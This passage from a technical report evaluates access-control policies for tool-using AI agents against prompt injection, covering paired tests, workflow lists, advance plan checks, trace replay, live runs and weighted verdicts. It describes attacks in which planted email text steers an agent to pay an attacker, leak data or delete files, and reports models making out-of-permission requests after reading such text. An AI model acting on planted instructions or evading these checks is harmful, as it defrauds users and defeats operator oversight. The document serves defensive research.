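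| Rule | Register lists the invoice's account | Register lists another account | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse payments after an untrusted read | Refused | Refused | 0 |
| Payee must appear in past transactions | Refused | Refused | 0 |
| Payee must appear on the bill | Allowed | Allowed | 0 |
| Payee must match the supplier register | Allowed | Refused | 1 |

The two versions here differ only in the register, so a rule must use the register to pass. The paired banking runs described earlier are less closely matched, because both the email and the payee change.

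The operator can add another version in which the email claims that the finance department has approved the account. This claim shouldn't affect the decision. Zhang and colleagues varied real and claimed permission separately in this way. Changing the real permission shifted the share of executed actions by 88 percentage points, while an untrusted claim shifted it by at most 1.6 points.

A test needs several pairs because a policy that handles a changed account may still miss an expired approval. Repeating one pair is no substitute for adding others. For this reason, *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) treats its 14 live tasks, not their repeated runs, as the independent units in its analysis.

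## Listing which workflows a policy still permits

A paired test covers one kind of call, but an operator may have dozens of workflows and needs to know which will still work. An average completion rate can't show this. In one *LEANGUARD* test, agents that could read records but not change anything completed 12.5% of legitimate tasks, compared with 53.1% without the policy. In telecom, however, where tasks rarely require a change, completion stayed at about 75%. A list of which workflows still work would show a telecom company that it could adopt the policy with little loss in completed tasks, and a travel agency that it couldn't.

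### Building the list

An operator can collect workflows from logs and from the people responsible for each task. Logs show what agents do and how often, but they tend to omit work that an existing policy blocks, because users stop asking for it. The people responsible for each task can supply those workflows, along with ones that happen only once a year.

Each entry describes the source of the data, what the fetched content decides, and the effect of the later action. Published test scenarios can provide a starting point. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe 12 workflows designed by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. In one, an assistant arranges a follow-up meeting with another company:

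| Part of the entry | Meeting workflow |
|---|---|
| Source | The user's calendar and confidential notes from the last meeting |
| What the fetched content decides | The attendees and the text of two emails |
| Effect | A calendar invitation, a recap to all five attendees, and a private reminder to the three colleagues |
| What must not happen | The other company learns that the user's company may sue it |

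The operator then gives each workflow one of four verdicts:

- **Permitted:** the policy allows the agent's usual route without a person's help.
- **Permitted with approval:** a person has to approve one or more calls, and the entry gives the number.
- **Permitted if replanned:** the policy refuses the usual route but allows another that completes the task.
- **Blocked:** the operator has found no route that the policy allows.

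The same settings must also stop the attacks the operator named. The diagnostic checks described earlier then classify each blocked workflow as a mechanism failure or a tuning failure.

### Checking a workflow before anything runs

Access-control researchers have studied a similar question since the 1990s. Companies often require different people to perform different steps of a process, for instance so that the person who signs for a delivery can't also countersign it. Such rules can conflict in ways that make the process impossible to finish. The workflow satisfiability problem is to determine whether a given set of rules does this.

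Crampton, Gutin and colleagues (2015), in *The bi-objective workflow satisfiability problem and workflow resiliency*, define it for a set of steps S, a set of users U, a set A of authorised step–user pairs and a set of constraints C. A plan assigns a user to every step:

π : S → U

A plan π is valid if (s, π(s)) ∈ A for every step s and π satisfies every constraint in C. The workflow is satisfiable if at least one valid plan exists. In a variation on the purchase-order example, two steps must be done by different people, but absences leave the same person as the only one authorised to do either. No valid plan exists, so the order can't be completed within the rules.

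A plan assigns a user to each step, so n users and k steps give nᵏ possible plans, or 262,144 for eight users and six steps. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but efficient algorithms exist for many practical cases with far more users than steps.

For an agent, the corresponding question is whether some sequence of calls a₁, …, aₙ completes the task, with the policy allowing each aᵢ after the calls before it. Two ideas from the older research carry over well:

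- A system can check before each step whether the remaining steps will still be possible. Under a session rule, this check would make the agent send the note about the room booking before it opens the salary file.
- When no valid plan exists, Crampton and colleagues look for the "least bad" one, which breaks the rules at the lowest cost. For an agent, this could be the route that needs the fewest approvals.

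These methods are harder to apply to agent policies that depend on the data passed between steps, as they often do. In *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems*, dos Santos and Ranise (2017) found that few of the methods take account of that data.

Some policies make a workflow impossible in a way that is easy to detect. For example, a rule might forbid a tool until a condition holds, when only that tool can meet the condition. Yu and colleagues checked for this when compiling written policies into rules, and corrected four cases in a set of retail rules. *Agentproof* (2026) applies similar checks to developers' graphs of an agent's steps. Of its 18 workflows, five had structural defects such as dead ends, and ten lacked the human approval step that a policy required. A workflow with a dead end may fail under any policy, so the operator should fix the dead end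 before recording whether a policy permits the workflow.

### Clearance mode and taint mode

Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, check a set of tools before a session starts. Each tool has a security policy that gives, among other things, the most sensitive data it handles. The levels are

Public < Internal < Confidential < Restricted

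If the tools have levels C₁ to Cₙ, the session takes the highest:

C = max(C₁, …, Cₙ)

In clearance mode, the system rejects the session if any tool's level is below C. In taint mode, it skips that test, so a lower-level tool can handle more sensitive data. In both modes, it rejects a session that combines Confidential or Restricted data with a tool that sends data outside the company. Other rules cover network zones and particular security controls.

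Schneider and colleagues ran every pair and triple from a catalogue of 16 tool policies:

| Combinations | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| 560 triples | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These figures count every combination equally, including ones nobody would use, so they don't estimate how much legitimate work the system would stop. They also depend on how many policies the catalogue has at each level. The individual results are more useful for listing workflows. For example, the email policy is incompatible with all 15 others in both modes.

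The check therefore blocks the project summary if the agent reads the material with the document tool and emails it to the manager. It treats all email as leaving the company, so it would also block the same email to an attacker. If the policy has to stop that attack, blocking the summary is a mechanism failure. An operator could add a separate tool that sends mail only to colleagues, which would let the check distinguish internal email from external email.

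The check also ignores the order of calls. It rejects a session that reads the salary file and sends a note, even if the note is sent first. Splitting the work into two sessions would allow both, so the verdict is "permitted if replanned". The invoice task can't be split this way if the second session needs data from the first.

Adding a tool to a workflow can't relax its restrictions, so any workflow that contains a blocked pair is also blocked. But checking pairs isn't enough to show that a longer workflow is allowed. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, a second in B and C, and a third in A and C. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three, so a workflow that uses all three is blocked.

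An advance check also has to be based on what a tool could read. Schneider and colleagues describe a harmless session in which an agent reads public documents, queries a product catalogue and posts a summary to Slack. A second check, at run time, allows the session because everything the agent actually reads is public. But their tool catalogue marks the document and database tools as Confidential, so by the stated rules the advance check would reject the session in both modes.

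### Checking the agent's plan

A more detailed check is possible if the agent writes its whole plan first, as CaMeL does. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, convert that plan into a diagram of all the paths it could take, and record which values come from untrusted sources. Software then searches for a path that breaks a rule. One of their example rules covers payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

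AG means "at every point on every path". The rule forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. It rejects the invoice plan before the agent opens the inbox. Taking the account number from the bank's records wouldn't help, because the amount would still come from the email.

When the search finds a violation, it returns the path that caused the violation, and the planner can try to repair the plan. For example, a security agent might plan to disconnect a computer without the required approval. The planner can add the approval step, so the workflow is permitted if replanned.

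CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies in advance. The others depended on facts available only at run time. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the two systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, without attacks. In 22 tasks, the plan didn't do what the user wanted under either system. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75 and disagreed on 16:

| | CaMeL allows the plan | CaMeL blocks the plan |
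|---|---|---|
| CaMeLoT allows the plan | 42 | 9 |
| CaMeLoT blocks the plan | 7 | 17 |

Most disagreements arose because CaMeL used run-time facts, such as who may read a file. CaMeLoT can also be too strict, since it treats a value as untrusted whenever it can't determine the source in advance.

### Replaying recorded traces

An operator can also run a policy on recorded tool calls and see which ones it would refuse. This takes few resources, and the results can match live decisions exactly. A replay in *LEANGUARD* reproduced all 7,720 decisions from its live runs on the τ²-bench benchmark.

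However, a replay is limited to what the trace contains. Kekatos and colleagues searched three sets of recorded runs for approvals. One of the sets, STAC, consists of attacks built from chains of individually harmless-looking calls.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 6,899 | 483 | 1,980 |
| Average user messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the change or harmful step | 0 | 3 (0.6%) | 1,039 (52.5%) |

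AgentDojo's users never reply to the agent, so they can't approve anything. In τ-bench, all 1,039 approvals were replies to agent messages that contained no tool call, so the user was confirming a proposal. Neither benchmark has a dedicated approval tool. The τ-bench approvals appear in ordinary conversation, so a replay that used only tool names would miss them.

Replaying an approval rule on AgentDojo therefore can't distinguish workflows that are permitted with approval from those that are blocked. τ-bench could help make that distinction, but only for legitimate work, since it contains no attacks.

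Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event:

| Fields | What they record |
|---|---|
| timestamp, session_id | When the event happened, and in which session |
| actor, tool, action | Who acted, with which tool, and what kind of action it was |
| object, recipient | What the action affected, and who received something |
| source, trust_domain | Where the information came from, and how far to trust that source |
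| approval_id | The approval that covers the action |
| state_before, state_after | The relevant state before and after the action |

None of the three attack benchmarks examined (AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge) records real times or the state before and after an action. Adding a field isn't always enough. For example, the approval field will stay empty if the user never gets a turn to approve. A confidentiality rule would also need a list of who may read the data, which isn't among the twelve fields.

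Replay also can't show how an agent would react to a refusal. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) deals with this by replaying only one decision at a time. The test takes a request from a live model and submits it under four access policies, restoring the same starting state each time. One policy gives broad access, and the other three limit the agent to the actions and resources its task needs.

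Five small models made 2,054 requests outside their task's permissions after reading planted text. Of these, 1,649 caused a harmful action under broad access, and none did under the narrow policies. No policy refused any of the 2,463 requests within the permissions. Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for each task, so this result shows that the software enforced them correctly, but not that an operator would write them correctly.

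After a refusal, each model got one new attempt, which Hagverdiyev did not count as part of the matched comparison. Under one of the narrow policies, this attempt was safe in 53.9% of cases with the worst model and 100% with the best. An attempt counted as safe if the agent took an authorised action or no action, so these figures don't show whether the agent finished the task.

Replaying recorded calls is also a poor way to test a design that hides content in variables, because the calls come from an agent that read all the content. A planner that saw only variable names would make different calls.

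Operators can run a similar check on current traffic. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how to evaluate a new policy on real requests without enforcing it, and count the decisions it would have changed. AWS treats a sustained count of zero as evidence that the policy won't block current traffic. But a week of logs may not include a payment that a company makes once a quarter.

### Running live agents

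Only a live run shows whether the agent can finish the task under the policy, but the result also reflects the agent's own mistakes. Results can vary even when no policy is being tested. Baek and colleagues report that institutes in Singapore and Korea ran the same scenarios with the same three models, ten times per scenario and model, in test environments they built separately. On the six scenarios designed in Singapore, one model met every correctness criterion in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of Korea's.

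Ten runs is also a small sample for a single workflow. If all ten succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 26%.

In some runs, the agent never takes the action that a safety criterion concerns, such as sending an email, and Baek and colleagues mark that criterion "not applicable". For one model on the Korean scenarios, this happened with 2.5% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 19.1% in Korea's. If an agent never proposes the consequential call, the workflow should stay on the list, marked as untested.

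A failed run may also mean that the agent missed a permitted route. In *LEANGUARD*'s τ²-bench tests, agents that were told only that a call hadn't run later met the missing requirement and completed 34 of 620 refused actions (5.5%). When they also received the reason and a hint, they completed 48 of 526 (9.1%). All five models were fairly small, so stronger ones might recover more often.

Software can also search for a permitted alternative to a refused call. *LEANGUARD* describes a tool that tries small changes to the call and proves that the policy allows the result. Of 252 refusals caused by an argument's value, it found a permitted change for 88. Most of these changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The proof shows only that the policy permits the new call, which may not be what the user wanted. If the tool finds no change, a permitted one may still exist outside its search.

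The three methods therefore suit different verdicts:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check before anything runs | Whether the policy allows a given plan, or any plan in a set | Facts available only at run time, and whether the agent would find the plan |
| Replay | How the policy decides on calls an agent has made | The agent's response to a refusal, unrecorded approvals and rare workflows |
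| Live runs | Whether this agent completes the task under this policy | Routes the agent never tries, and steps it never reaches |

An operator can check every workflow in advance, replay those that appear in the logs, and run live only those that matter most or whose check and replay disagree.

### Eight workflows under four policies

The verdicts below are this report's own reasoning, not test results. The policies have to stop text planted in an email from making the agent pay an attacker's account, send data to an attacker's address or delete one of the user's files. Emails are untrusted, while company records and the user's request are trusted. The four policies are:

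- **Session rule:** after the agent reads untrusted or confidential data, it can't send, pay, write or delete.
- **Action-type rule:** a person must approve every message, payment and deletion. A reviewer is available, can recognise the attacks, and will answer at most two requests per task.
- **Provenance rule:** a payee must appear in past transactions, and a message's recipient in the user's request or the company directory. A file to be deleted must appear in the request.
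- **Variables:** the planning model can't see untrusted or confidential content. The decision to act and the payee, recipient or file must be trusted. A message's recipient must also be allowed to read its contents. The planner may use a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text to decide on a calendar entry.

| Workflow | Session rule | Action-type rule | Provenance rule | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
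| Read the salary file, then send a colleague a note about a room booking | Replan | Approval | Permitted | Permitted |
| Summarise project emails for the manager, who may read them all | Blocked (mechanism) | Approval | Permitted | Permitted |
| Pay an emailed invoice from a known supplier | Blocked (mechanism) | Approval | Permitted | Replan |
| Pay a new supplier's first emailed invoice | Blocked (mechanism) | Approval | Blocked (mechanism) | Blocked (mechanism) |
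| Carry out an emailed to-do list of ten messages and payments, some to new contacts | Blocked (mechanism) | Blocked (tuning) | Blocked (mechanism) | Blocked (mechanism) |
| Add a meeting found in an email to the user's private calendar | Blocked (tuning) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Delete the largest file in a folder that only the user can write to | Permitted | Approval | Blocked (mechanism) | Permitted |
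| Send outside attendees named in the request a recap of confidential meeting notes | Blocked (tuning) | Approval | Permitted | Blocked (tuning) |

**Session rule.** The agent can send the note if it does so before opening the salary file. It can delete the largest file because the folder listing is neither untrusted nor confidential. The summary, both invoices and the to-do list are mechanism failures because, like the attacks, they require the agent to read an email and then send something or pay. The calendar entry is not a mechanism failure, because none of the attacks uses the calendar and the operator can exempt that tool. The operator could also allow the recap by restricting the session only after untrusted reads, since the meeting notes are confidential but trusted.

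Under the action-type rule, the calendar entry needs no approval because it isn't a message, payment or deletion. Six workflows need one approval each. The to-do list needs ten, so the operator would have to raise the limit, and reviewers would have to stay alert through all ten. If nobody is available overnight, only the calendar entry goes through.

The provenance rule allows the note, the summary and the recap because it checks only recipients, and the calendar entry has none. Like the payee rule, it accepts the known supplier and refuses the new one. The new contacts in the to-do list cause the same problem. The user didn't name the largest file, so the rule can't distinguish it from another file in the folder that an attacker wants deleted.

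**Variables.** The agent can send the note and the summary while the salary data and project emails stay hidden. The planner can read the folder listing because it is trusted. To pay the known supplier, it must take the account number from the bank's records, because the policy blocks the one in the email. A new supplier has no such record, so that payment fails. The to-do list fails because the planner would have to read untrusted items to choose its actions. The recap fails because the outside attendees aren't allowed to read the notes. The operator could drop that condition and still stop the listed attacks, since the attacker's address isn't trusted.

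The recap also shows how much the verdicts depend on which attacks the operator includes. Suppose the operator adds the leak from the meeting scenario, in which the other company learns about the possible lawsuit. The recap and the leak use the same notes and go to the same people. The session rule, the provenance rule and the variables design can't distinguish them, so the recap becomes a mechanism failure under all three. A reviewer who reads the message could still approve the recap and reject the leak.

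### Weighting the list by use

Some workflows are far more common than others. If wᵢ is the number of times a company uses workflow i, the share of its work with verdict v is

share(v) = Σ wᵢ · 1[verdictᵢ = v] / Σ wᵢ

Here 1[…] is 1 if the workflow has that verdict and 0 otherwise. Suppose a company's monthly total is 200 tasks: 20 notes, 40 summaries, 60 payments to known suppliers, 5 to new suppliers, 10 to-do lists, 50 calendar entries, 5 deletions and 10 recaps. With the original attacks, the shares are:

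| Policy | Permitted | Permitted if replanned | Permitted with approval | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session rule | 2.5% | 10% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Action-type rule | 25% | 0% | 70% | 5% |
| Provenance rule | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Variables | 57.5% | 30% | 0% | 12.5% |

The provenance rule permits only five of the eight workflows, but those make up 90% of this company's work. The action-type rule blocks the least but requires 140 approvals a month.

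Payments to new suppliers are only 2.5% of the tasks, but the company may not be able to function without them. It should decide beforehand which workflows are essential and reject any policy that blocks one, even if the policy's weighted total is high.

### Keeping the list current

A small change to a policy can alter many verdicts. For example, correcting one Slack rule in NOMOS sharply reduced the legitimate work the agent completed. After any change, the operator should therefore repeat the advance checks and replays for the whole list, and repeat live runs for every workflow whose verdict changes.

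New or updated tools affect the workflows that use them, and their descriptions may also need to change. Schneider and colleagues suggest that developers write the policy for their own tool, but that a central security team set the minimum requirements because developers tend to prefer permissive rules.

Fixed rules decide a given call the same way whichever model the agent uses. But a new model can change which calls the agent proposes and whether it recovers from a refusal, so workflows listed as "permitted if replanned" need new live runs. If a model also acts as the judge, replacing it changes the policy itself, and the whole list needs retesting.

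The published list should give the date, the versions of the policy, tools and model, the settings, and the method and number of runs behind each verdict. It should also include the attacks the policy has to block, with results for each, because otherwise a policy that allowed everything would have the best list.

Any list will leave out some workflows, because users keep finding new tasks for their agents. An operator can estimate the gap by comparing the list with later logs. If 12 of the next 100 tasks match no entry, the list covers about 88% of current requests. The true gap may be larger, because the logs omit tasks that users have given up requesting.
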